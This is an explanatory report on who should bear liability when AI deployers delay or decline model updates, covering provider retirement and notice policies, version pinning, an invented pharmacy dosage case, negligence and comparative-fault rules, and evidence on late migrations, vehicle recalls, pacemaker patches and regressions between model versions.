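# Who should bear the risk when users decline or delay AI model updates

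## What an AI model update is and who can refuse it

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a company adjusts through training until the model writes useful text or carries out tasks. Developers often replace their models, and a new version may correct faults that made the old one dangerous. Businesses that build on a model do not always switch, and many can keep using the old version for months. People who have downloaded a model can run it for as long as they like. If the old version then injures someone, courts and legislators have to decide who pays and who should have acted.

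This report distinguishes four parties. The provider is the company that develops a model and supplies it or its updates, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the model in its own service or product. The end user is the person who uses that service or product, and a third party is anyone harmed by the model who had no say in which version was running. One company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

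### What changes in an update

The word "update" covers several different kinds of change. The most far-reaching is a release of new weights, in which the provider trains a new version whose answers may differ on any question, including those the old version handled well. Engineers call it a regression when the new version fails at a task the old one did correctly. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud sells access to OpenAI's models, warns customers that behaviour and compatibility may change after a version upgrade and advises them to test first. Sometimes the deployer's software has to change too. When Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2026, the successor did not support several ways of making a request that the old model had accepted, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

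A much smaller change is a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The provider writes the system prompt for its own chat app, but deployers normally write theirs. A deployer can therefore add an instruction such as "never state a dose for a child" in an afternoon, without waiting for the provider.

Providers and deployers can also add a filter without changing the model's weights. The filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that screens inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classes as dangerous.

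Last, a provider can stop running a version, and the date it does so is the version's retirement. Stopping a version counts as an update because it moves people who have refused all the others. A safety update is a change in any of these forms that the provider releases to remove or reduce a known danger.

### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Providers also offer names without dates. Some are short forms of a snapshot's name. For example, claude-opus-4-5 refers to the same model as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, and both retire together. Others are moving aliases, which the provider can point to a new model at any time. According to Google's release notes, the alias gemini-flash-latest moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on January 21, 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. A deployer whose software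 used that alias got a new model twice in four months without changing its code.

As of July 2026, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a "latest" alias. Later that month it limited the promise to breaking changes, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of edits to Google's documentation. A breaking change would stop existing software from working. Under that wording, Google may not have to notify users before switching to a model that gives different medical answers but leaves the software running.

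Pinning means choosing to stay on one snapshot instead of moving automatically to newer ones. Google advises that most apps in real use should name a specific stable model, and OpenAI tells customers to run typical requests through both the old and the new model before they switch. A deployer that pins while it tests is therefore following its provider's instructions. It is harder to say how long the testing may reasonably take when the old snapshot is dangerous.

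### How long a snapshot lasts

Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a model starts as active and may become legacy, meaning it gets no further updates. It then becomes deprecated, which means it still works but Anthropic has named a replacement and a retirement date. Once it is retired, all requests to it fail. OpenAI has three official states, which are active, deprecated and shutdown. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also uses the label "legacy" to signal that developers should probably move on. Google sorts its models into stable, preview, latest and experimental, according to how firm the name is. It sells them under different rules through a developer interface and through Google Cloud, its platform for businesses.

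| Provider | Notice before retirement | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
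| Google, developer interface | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for Gemini 4 Argon, both stable models; at least 2 weeks for previews | Go to a successor model in several recent cases |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out; no new customers in the final month | Fail |

Actual notice periods sometimes differ from these rules. Every dated retirement that Anthropic announced in 2026 came 60 to 62 days after the notice, so the minimum is now typical. Claude Opus 3, whose retirement was announced in June 2025, had 189 days. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 snapshots the full six months, but on October 14, 2026 it gave several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots only three months, without explaining why.

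Google has been the hardest to predict. On September 18, 2026, it wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. On November 2 it deprecated two of them, and from December 1 it sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the newer model's price. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 as its most capable model, and will send requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, nine weeks after Argon's launch. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* still defined a shutdown as turning the model off completely. Requests to a model that is off fail, so the problem is visible at once and someone has to fix it. When requests are rerouted instead, the service keeps running on a different model, so a deployer that pinned a stable name and ignored Google's email gets the update without installing it.

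A model can also be unavailable on one platform while still supported on another. Google's developer interface began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash on October 8, 2026, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed the model as supported on November 16. Anthropic lets Amazon set retirement dates for its models on Amazon Bedrock, and lets Google set them on the version of Anthropic's service that Google manages.

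These notice periods start when the provider announces a model's retirement, which can be much later than the release of a safer successor. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, went on sale in November 2026, and Anthropic has said it will not retire the model before November 9, 2027, whatever it releases in between.

### Five arrangements

Who can install, refuse or impose an update depends mostly on where the model runs.

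In a consumer chat app, the provider decides nearly everything. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29, 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It had removed the model once before, around the launch of GPT-5, and restored it after some paying subscribers said they needed more time. Users can complain, sometimes with success, but they cannot choose to keep a model. At most they get a delay, which tends to be longer for those who pay more. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT, until April 3. When it announced in May 2026 that o3 would leave ChatGPT after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30, only paying users could still select them. Users have no say over the system prompt or the filters.

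A hosted model also runs on the provider's computers, but the deployer's software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The deployer installs an update by changing the model name in its software. It can refuse by leaving the name alone, which works until the provider retires the old model. The provider can impose the change by setting a retirement date or by rerouting requests to the new model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available through the API, so deployers could keep using it for a time after consumers lost access. After a model is shut down, some deployers may be able to keep using it by buying dedicated capacity. The deployer's customers have no say in these decisions and will not know which version they are using unless the deployer tells them.

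Cloud companies that resell models sometimes turn the choice into a setting. Microsoft offers three for its standard deployments, and the customer can change the setting later:

- "Upgrade once new default version becomes available" moves the deployment whenever Microsoft makes a new version the default, after at least two weeks' notice. At retirement the deployment is normally on a newer version already; if it is not, it moves to the current default.
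- "Once the current version expires" keeps the old version running up to its retirement date and then moves the deployment to the next available version.
- "Opt out of automatic model version upgrades" keeps the old version until the customer changes it by hand. At retirement the deployment stops accepting requests and returns errors.

The last two have the same effect for months, until the day one customer gets a model it may never have tested and the other gets an outage. In most regions, Microsoft installs the new version locally so that the upgrade can go ahead. But in its US government cloud, it does not automatically upgrade a deployment if the new version is missing from that region and deployment type, so a public body there could have chosen automatic upgrades and still be on the old model.

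An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. A deployer that downloads one runs its own copy on its own machines, so only the deployer can install an update, and it can refuse indefinitely. The provider can publish a better version and urge people to adopt it, but it cannot withdraw copies that others hold. When Microsoft retired Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on its cloud in favour of Llama 3.3, customers there lost access to the older models, but companies that had downloaded the weights could keep running them.

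A model inside a device, such as a car or a bedside monitor, usually changes only when the device's maker sends out new software. If another company trained the model, that company can supply a fix but cannot install it. Depending on the design, the maker can force the update or the owner can delay it. If the device never goes online, someone has to bring the update to it.

### Filters behind a pinned snapshot

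Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but everything around them can still change. On a hosted platform, the provider can add a filter in front of an old snapshot or loosen an existing one while the deployer's software keeps requesting the same version by name.

The published rules barely cover changes to filters that the company runs itself. Anthropic and OpenAI attach their notice periods to models, and both also list the request parameters or endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) that they are withdrawing, but neither list includes a notice period for such changes. Google's assurance that stable models "usually don't change" covers only the model, and "usually" allows exceptions. The position is clearer for filters that the deployer calls or turns on. In April 2025, OpenAI gave six months' notice before withdrawing its older text-moderation models, which developers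 used for screening. Google offers a check against prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or document meant to hijack a model), but according to Tech Dev Notes it is off by default when a model is operating a computer.

This means that a snapshot a deployer tested in March may be part of a somewhat different system in June. It also gives the provider of a hosted model a much milder option than retirement, which is to block one kind of dangerous answer for every customer at once, including those who have pinned, and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Filters are crude, and one that blocks wrong doses may also block some right ones. Still, a provider that runs the model cannot easily argue that the deployer's pinning left it unable to act.

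### The pharmacy example

This report uses an invented case to test the rules. A pharmacy chain runs an advice assistant on a pinned snapshot of a hosted model. On day 0 the provider announces a successor that corrects dangerous answers about dosage. The chain stays on the old snapshot for 90 days. On day 40 a customer follows the assistant's advice, takes too much of a medicine and is injured.

The chain is the deployer, and the customer is an end user. If the customer had given the dose to a child, the child would be a third party.

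Suppose the provider also gives notice of retirement on day 0. With Anthropic's usual 60 days, the old snapshot would still answer on day 40, but the chain could not have kept it for 90 days. With OpenAI's six months, the chain could have. With the 29 days that Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, the successor would have answered the customer's question, and the injury might never have happened. On Microsoft's cloud, the outcome could depend on which of three settings someone at the chain chose when the assistant was built, perhaps a year earlier. The 90-day delay is therefore partly the provider's doing. It is possible only because the provider kept the old snapshot running, either under a long notice period or because it had not yet given notice.

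The chain also had options besides adopting the new model or doing nothing. While it tested the new model, it could have added a line to the system prompt, filtered dosage answers itself, or sent dosage questions to a pharmacist.

### The legal terms

A firm is liable in negligence if it owed the injured person a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable firm in its position would have done, and so caused the harm. In the pharmacy case, a court would look at the first 40 days and ask what the provider told the chain, how soon a careful chain would have updated, and whether either firm could have blocked the bad answers in the meantime.

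Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person has to prove that the thing the law holds the defendant responsible for, typically a defective product, caused the harm.

A product defect is a failing that makes a product less safe than the law requires. American courts usually distinguish manufacturing faults, design faults, and missing or inadequate warnings. Under European Union and United Kingdom law, a product is, broadly, defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect.

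Under comparative fault, a court reduces or splits the damages according to each party's share of the blame. Suppose the customer loses $100,000, and the court puts 60% of the blame on the chain, 30% on the provider and 10% on the customer, who ignored the label on the packet. The customer can then recover $90,000.

Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full damages from any one of the liable parties. The customer could demand all $90,000 from the provider, even though the provider's share is only $30,000. Where the rule does not apply, the customer has to collect each party's share from that party.

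A party that has paid the injured person more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution, so the provider could seek $60,000 from the chain. If the chain has gone bankrupt, the provider may never recover that money. Joint and several liability thus shifts the risk of a defendant's insolvency from the injured customer to the other defendants.

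## How many users update late, and why

The pharmacy chain stayed on a dangerous snapshot for 90 days. A court deciding whether that was careless would want to know how long other deployers take to update. Nobody has published that figure, or data on how many deployers refuse or delay an update that a provider released for safety. Providers of hosted models could work it out, because every request names the model it is meant for, but they keep those counts private. The nearest substitutes are a large study of what developers do when a model is retired, and a longer record of how people patch software, cars and heart implants.

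### What developers do when a model retires

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for dated code changes ("commits") from 2024 to September 2026 that replaced a model OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had deprecated. The search returned 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement and studied timing in the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down.

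A keyword search also catches many commits unrelated to leaving a model. Two graduate researchers in Kim's group independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be real moves away from a retired model. The rest included documentation edits and changes that moved a project onto that model. These false matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it, so they made developers look more punctual than they were. In the raw data, 72% of the commits came after shutdown; after correcting for the false matches, Kim estimates the share at 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The median change in the raw data came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the provider's announcement.

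Kim's summary describes these late changes as coming after the application had started failing, which is a stronger claim than the two readers' findings support. The readers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live service, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. The share of all moves that were clearly repairs is therefore closer to a third than to four fifths. Some developers surely had an outage and did not mention it, while others had stopped using the application.

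Only 9% of the late fixes came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. A project's popularity made no difference, as 82% of moves came late both among projects with no GitHub stars and among those with 100 or more.

### Does longer notice help?

Kim's main explanation for lateness is short notice. After correction, 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models came late, against 66% for OpenAI's, which usually get longer notice, and 64% for Google's. The uncorrected shares for individual retirements look like this:

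| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 13% |

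Kim fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a late move change as notice gets longer. The odds are the chance that a move is late divided by the chance that it is not, so 89% late means odds of about 8 to 1. In Kim's equation, the logarithm of the odds equals a constant plus b times the logarithm of the notice in days. The estimate of b is −1.36 with the correction for false matches and −1.52 without it. Under either estimate, making the notice 2.7 times as long cuts the odds by about three quarters.

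For example, if 89% are late at 60 days, the equation with the corrected figure gives about 64% late at 180 days, close to what Kim found for OpenAI, and about 41% at one year.

Kim's regression looks more certain than it is because it uses more than 2,000 commits, while the length of notice varies only between retirements, and there were only 13 of those. Across the 13 retirements, the correlation is −0.53 (p = 0.06), so chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about 6% of the time. Most of the short notices came from Anthropic and most of the long ones from OpenAI (OpenAI's o1-preview, with 91 days, is an exception), so the data cannot cleanly separate the effect of notice from other differences between the two companies' customers. Even with six months' notice, 97% of the GPT-4 vision preview's users moved late.

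Much therefore depends on the Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants that OpenAI shut down on August 26, 2026 after a year's warning. Kim points out that leaving it meant rewriting code, while leaving a model usually means changing a name, and that this may have pushed developers to plan ahead. The 13% who left late is also too low a figure, because Kim stopped collecting data in September, about a month after the shutdown. If those who left late were as slow as the late movers elsewhere, only about 27% of them had appeared in the data by then, and the final share would be around 35%. That is still far below the figures for the Claude models. A year's notice probably helps a good deal, though less than a comparison of 89% with 13% suggests.

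A shutdown date may have to be firm to make developers hurry. Google moved the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and developers kept leaving at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before or after either date. Kim could not tell whether this was because Google switched the model off gradually or because projects depended on it less. When Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, each on about 60 days' notice, developers made 25 times the usual number of fixes in the following week.

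Providers lose few customers when they give short notice. Among commits that named the new model, 8% switched to another company, and the share was about the same whether or not the retirement had broken something. Another 16% added a second provider and kept the first.

### What broke, and how few had chosen to pin

Failures after a model is retired are not always visible. In 14 of 180 genuine moves, about 8%, the developers had written code that caught the error and substituted something else, such as an apology, an empty result or a demonstration mode. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's analysis feature failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models. A pharmacy assistant built this way could stop giving real advice without anyone at the chain noticing.

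In 94% of the moves from one model to another, the developer had to edit the program's source code because the model's name was written there and not in a settings file. Most of the edits were small. The median was 6 new lines for applications that only sent prompts to the model, 63 for agents, which can use tools, and 693 for applications whose developers had fine-tuned the old model, meaning trained it further on their own data.

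Deliberate pinning was rarely to blame. The two readers agreed that a pinned snapshot had caused the trouble in 6 of 118 genuine moves, though they agreed less often on this question than on the others, and Kim treats the figure as a lower bound. Still, most developers who stay on an old model seem to have typed its name into their code once and never gone back to it, rather than decided to stay. They miss safety updates just as developers who pin on purpose do, but a developer who chose stability and was testing the new version has a much better defence than one who never looked.

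### Retirements are not safety updates

Kim's study provides little direct evidence about safety updates. It covers only public code, and only projects that eventually switched models in a commit whose message named the old one. Leaving out projects that never switched makes the late share look smaller than it is. But developers fixing an outage are probably more likely to name the retired model than those doing routine maintenance, which would make the share look larger. Many of the projects are also hobby projects, and a hospital or bank may manage updates more carefully.

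The bigger gap is that when a model is retired it stops working, so the owner eventually has to act or give up the application. After a safety update, the old snapshot keeps answering, wrong doses included, and the deployer gets no error message. One would therefore expect deployers to install safety updates later than in Kim's figures. But a notice saying "this model gives dangerous dosage advice" might move people faster than one saying "this model will close in October". Nobody has tested this on AI deployers, but there is much better evidence on how people who run ordinary software, drive recalled cars or treat heart patients respond to warnings of danger.

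### Security holes, cars and heart implants

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches measures how fast organisations fix known security flaws, including those that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists as already being used by attackers. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. The 43-day figure presumably covers only the flaws that were fixed, since a median for the whole list can't be calculated when about three quarters of the flaws remained open.

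CyberScoop reports that the sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, studied in 2025. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that the security company Qualys contributed over a billion anonymised patching records from four successive editions. This is probably the closest comparison for the pharmacy case. The danger was public, attackers were exploiting it, and the organisations had technical staff, yet most of the flaws stayed at least partly open.

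Cars have the best records of how many owners get a fix. When a US manufacturer recalls a vehicle, it must write to the owner, generally repair the fault for free, and report how many vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the federal road safety regulator, gives the share of recalled vehicles repaired by the fifth quarterly report after the repair became available, excluding vehicles that were exported, scrapped or stolen. For vehicles that the major manufacturers recalled from 2018 to 2022, the share was 62.1%. More recent figures, which cover every kind of vehicle, vary from year to year. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives averages of 61.5% for recalls begun in 2021 and 73.4% for those begun in 2024.

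So after about 15 months, around a third of owners had not gotten a free repair for a safety fault. The repair rate was also higher when the remedy came sooner. Around 80% of vehicles were repaired when the manufacturer notified owners of a remedy within 60 days of reporting the fault, compared with around 50% when the remedy took a year. NHTSA suggests that owners who ask for a repair and find no parts may give up. That is plausible, but the slow repairs also include huge recalls of old cars, such as those for Takata's exploding air bags, and owners of old cars respond poorly to any recall.

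Recall completion rates are much lower for child seats, tyres and equipment than for cars, which NHTSA attributes mainly to the lack of an owner register like the one car makers have. Like a car maker, the provider of a hosted model has a record of its customers, with an account and an email address for each. The publisher of an open-weight model is closer to a child-seat maker, because people who download the weights may leave no address.

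Abbott sent out two fixes for the same danger in heart implants by different routes. In 2016 an investment firm reported that attackers could reach certain pacemakers and defibrillators through the home monitors that send the devices' data to clinics. Abbott, which was taking over their maker, St. Jude Medical, sent the first fix, a patch for the monitors, over the network in January 2017. Saxon, who chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, reported in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that the patch had reached about 300,000 monitors within two months, covering more than 80% of the patients whose devices clinics were actively monitoring.

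The other fix was new firmware, the software inside the implant itself. A clinician had to install it in person, which took about three minutes. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) estimated that about 25% of active devices had received it by September 2019, two years after the first version came out. Distance from a clinic cannot be the whole reason, because Saxon's early count also found a rate of about 25%, and it covered only patients who had visited a clinic since the warning.

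The comparison is imperfect, since a failed update to a box on the bedside table is much less alarming than a failed update to a pacemaker. But it fits the evidence from cars. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) reports that, according to NHTSA officials, recalls a manufacturer can fix by sending software to the car have very high completion rates because the owner has hardly anything to do. Such recalls were still a small share of the total.

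### An automatic patch on top of an old version

The heart devices also produced a case in which the automatic fix and the skipped one combined badly. *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (Qian, Channels and colleagues) describes a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator shocked her while she was sitting on her couch, and again two hours later. Her home monitor had received its patch automatically, but her implant still had the old firmware, even though clinicians had checked it often.

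The monitor had connected to the implant and dropped the connection several times in a short period. The old firmware treated that pattern as a possible attack and put the implant into a basic backup mode, which responded at a much lower heart rate than her doctors had set. The device most likely shocked her because it mistook a fast but different rhythm for a dangerous one. The doctors could not confirm this because the backup mode keeps no recordings.

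Qian and colleagues report that about 0.30% of some 83,000 monitored defibrillators of these types went into backup mode in this way, and that none of the affected devices had the new firmware. Abbott put the rate of complications from updating a defibrillator at 0.011%. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a switch to backup mode is not itself an injury, but the gap is large. The usual argument for waiting had been that no hacker was known to have attacked a patient through these devices, but the old version could also fail when the equipment around it changed. A pinned snapshot can fail in the same way when the provider changes the filters in front of it.

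### Why people wait

Some people do not know there is anything to install. The car industry has more data on this reason than on any other. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) cites one manufacturer's finding that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving the recall letters, and a pilot project whose door-to-door canvassers found nearly half of the registration details wrong. Kim's study found a similar problem with notices sent to the email account of a contractor who had set up the connection to the model and then left. Several developers learned from an error message that a model had been retired. Kim did not count how many never saw the notice.

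Neglect is harder to identify because, from outside, it looks the same as a decision to wait. The best evidence comes from 85 projects in Kim's data that went through two or more retirements. They were late 73% of the time at both the first retirement and later ones, although they fixed the later ones sooner, at a median of 22 days after shutdown rather than 45. Most were late again even though they knew from experience that models retire. This may have been sensible, since a hobbyist loses little by waiting for a failure that is obvious and takes six lines to fix. But waiting is dangerous when the old model keeps working and gives bad advice.

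Inconvenience is one reason people put off fixes. GAO reviewed ten years of research on car recalls and interviewed 27 organisations. It lists convenience among the five main influences on whether owners get repairs done, along with awareness, how dangerous the fault seems, the supply of parts and the age of the car. Fourteen of the 27 organisations said that owners consider how long the repair takes and how far away the dealer is. Security staff often have more flaws to fix than they have time for, according to Verizon research reported by CyberScoop. A deployer running dozens of AI applications may have the same problem, but one with a single model does not.

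The work of updating explains lateness poorly in Kim's data, although deployers would probably name testing and the fear of regressions as their main reasons. Developers with fine-tuned applications, who faced by far the most work, were late 65% of the time, while those with the simplest applications were late 73% of the time. We would expect the opposite if the work were holding people back, though there were only 62 fine-tuned cases. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. This does not prove that a deployer who cites testing is making it up, since developers may test without saying so in a commit message and a regulated business has more to lose than a volunteer. But it does suggest that a court should ask to see the test results.

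Fear of the update itself does show up in the heart-device figures. *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates* (Saxon and Varma, 2020) found that patients who depended on their pacemaker were less likely to get the new firmware. According to a summary by Qian and colleagues, 17 of about 417,000 devices had to be removed after a failed update, and Saxon and Varma considered delay justifiable because no security breaches of the devices had been reported. Doctors also had little practice weighing this kind of risk. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, the security engineer Stephanie Domas said it was really the first time they had faced such a decision. A deployer choosing between a known dosage fault and the unknown faults of a new model is in a similar position, but it usually has a better fallback, since it can send dosage questions to a person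 while it decides.

In some fields, the law or a regulator requires revalidation, a new round of checks, before a changed product goes back into use. The evidence that this causes delays comes from makers. Medtronic, another maker of heart implants, told SecurityWeek that required regulatory review was part of why its security patches took so long. There are no public figures on how often revalidation delays deployers of AI models, or for how long. It is the only reason on this list that a deployer cannot remove through more effort, and it should leave written records.

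Attachment to a particular model is the least measured reason for updating late. The subscribers who campaigned for GPT-4o show that some end users feel it, and a business may be attached to a model for commercial reasons if its customers like the assistant's manner. Kim's method could not have detected this attachment, because commits record developers' changes and almost never mention regret about losing the old model.

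## Safety fixes, ordinary new versions and updates that make things worse

In the pharmacy example, it is easy to say that the chain should have switched, because the provider announced that the new snapshot corrected dangerous dosage answers. Real release notes are seldom so clear. Most new versions give better answers in general, but some are worse at the task a particular deployer needs. It makes sense to blame a deployer for staying on an old version only if the newer one would have been safer for the people the deployer serves and the deployer could have known that.

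### What counts as a safety update

A safety update must be aimed at a known danger. A danger is a way the old version can injure people or cause them some other serious loss, such as by giving a wrong dose or leaking medical records. It is known if the provider knew about it when it released the update, whether or not it told anyone.

Much of what providers release falls outside this definition. An upgrade adds ability, such as longer answers or better code. A cost-saving release replaces a model with one that is cheaper to run. European product liability law draws a similar line, since a better version on the market does not by itself make the old one defective. In a forced migration, the provider retires the old version and everyone has to move. The term describes how a change reaches the deployer, so the change may be a safety update or may only save the provider money.

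The definition depends on what the provider knew and intended, so an update can meet it and still make a particular service more dangerous. To check, a deployer can list the kinds of request its service gets and calculate the expected harm under the old and new versions. For each kind, it multiplies the number of requests by the chance of a harmful answer and by the severity of the harm, then adds up the results. The new version is safer for that service if its total is lower.

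### Four hard cases

Suppose a release corrects the pharmacy assistant's doses but makes it worse at spotting medicines that are dangerous together. Each month the assistant gets 2,000 questions about doses, and the number it answers dangerously falls from 20 to 2. It also gets 500 questions about combining medicines, and the number it answers dangerously rises from 2 to 15. Total dangerous answers fall from 22 to 17, so the new version is safer if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. But if a missed combination does twice as much harm as a wrong dose, the weighted total rises from 24 to 32.

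The release is a safety update in both cases, because the provider issued it to correct the doses. In the second case, though, the chain has a good reason to decline it. That doesn't excuse leaving the doses uncorrected, because the chain could send only the dosage questions to the new snapshot.

A new model may also be safer on average without correcting any fault that the provider has identified in the old one. That is an upgrade, and a deployer that declines it is not ignoring a known danger. The average comes from the provider's own tests, which may not include questions like the deployer's. The distinction between an upgrade and a safety fix is less clear if the provider publishes a finding that the old model gives harmful medical answers five times as often as the new one, because any pharmacy using the old model would recognise that the danger applies to it.

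A release that bundles a safety fix with a price rise is still a safety update, but the price affects how long a deployer can reasonably delay it. An extra $4,000 a month is little for a pharmacy chain to pay to avoid poisoning customers, but it might force a charity to close its helpline. The provider also chose to bundle the two, so its complaint that customers refused to pay is weaker if it could have put a free filter in front of the old model instead.

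The hardest case to judge fairly is a release whose notes omit the danger it removes. Suppose the provider knew that the old version was doubling some children's doses, but wrote only that the new one has "improved reliability on health topics". The chain cannot tell this safety update from a routine release, so it has no particular reason to hurry. Providers sometimes have a good reason to keep notes vague, because details of a security hole help attackers exploit the versions still in use. But nobody can exploit a wrong dose in that way, so vague notes protect only the provider in this case.

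### What an average hides

Engineers usually compare two versions by giving both the same test questions. Suppose the pharmacy chain has 1,000 of them. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 940, which looks like a clear improvement. The gain of 40 is the difference between 65 questions that the new version fixes and 25 that it breaks:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
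| Old version right | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The chain cannot find the 25 regressions from the two scores alone. A version that fixed 40 questions and broke none would also score 940, and so would one that fixed 100 and broke 60. The chain has to compare the two versions' answers question by question.

If the 25 regressions are scattered at random, the chain's customers as a whole are still better off. But suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions concern people with kidney disease, who need lower doses of many medicines, and that all 25 regressions fall among them. The old version got 45 of those 50 right and the new one gets 20, so the error rate for kidney patients rises from 10% to 60%. For everyone else it falls from 10% to about 3%, because the new version gets 920 of the other 950 questions right instead of 855.

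A kidney patient injured by the new version would correctly say that the chain should have waited, while a customer injured by the old version that same week, on one of the 65 questions the new version fixes, would say it should have updated sooner. The chain can answer both only if it has looked at the groups separately and acted on the results, for instance by updating for most customers and sending kidney patients to a pharmacist.

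### How often new versions regress

A model's behaviour can change between versions, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed for early versions of ChatGPT in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* More recent experiments measure the individual gains and losses behind a change in the average.

The most careful of them is Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They put 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping every setting the same except the model's name. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question 50 times per model, which produced 135,000 answers. They called a question reliably better or worse only if the share of right answers had moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. As a check, they shuffled the version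 labels 1,000 times and reran the procedure, which found no reliable changes in at least 95% of the shuffles.

| Move | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
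| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even where the average score rose, newer versions did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. These shares are probably higher than most deployers would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail. Tests that every version nearly always passes would show few declines.

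Xu and Wu's medical results are relevant to the pharmacy's problem. On the 57 medical questions in their knowledge test, GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% and GPT-5.5 only 68.1%, although GPT-5.5 did better on the test as a whole. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 74.4%. The 3.2-point fall amounts to less than two questions, and they did not test whether it was more than chance. These are also exam questions, which are very different from a customer's question about cough syrup. Still, a pharmacy that had read only the overall score would have had no reason to check for a decline in medicine.

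Some of the losses matter only to certain deployers. On the instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under a strict marking scheme, but only 0.04 points below under one that forgave small formatting differences. A person reading the answer might not notice any change, but a program that reads the dose from a fixed place might fail.

Xu and Wu's results also show that a quick test can be unreliable. Across all their comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, they found 202 reliable regressions. When they picked one answer per question from each model at random, only 87 of the 202 showed up as a right answer turning wrong. Another 88 right answers turned wrong in that sample without being reliable regressions. So a deployer that asks each question once can expect to miss more than half of the real regressions, and about half of the apparent regressions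 it finds would not be confirmed by 50 runs.

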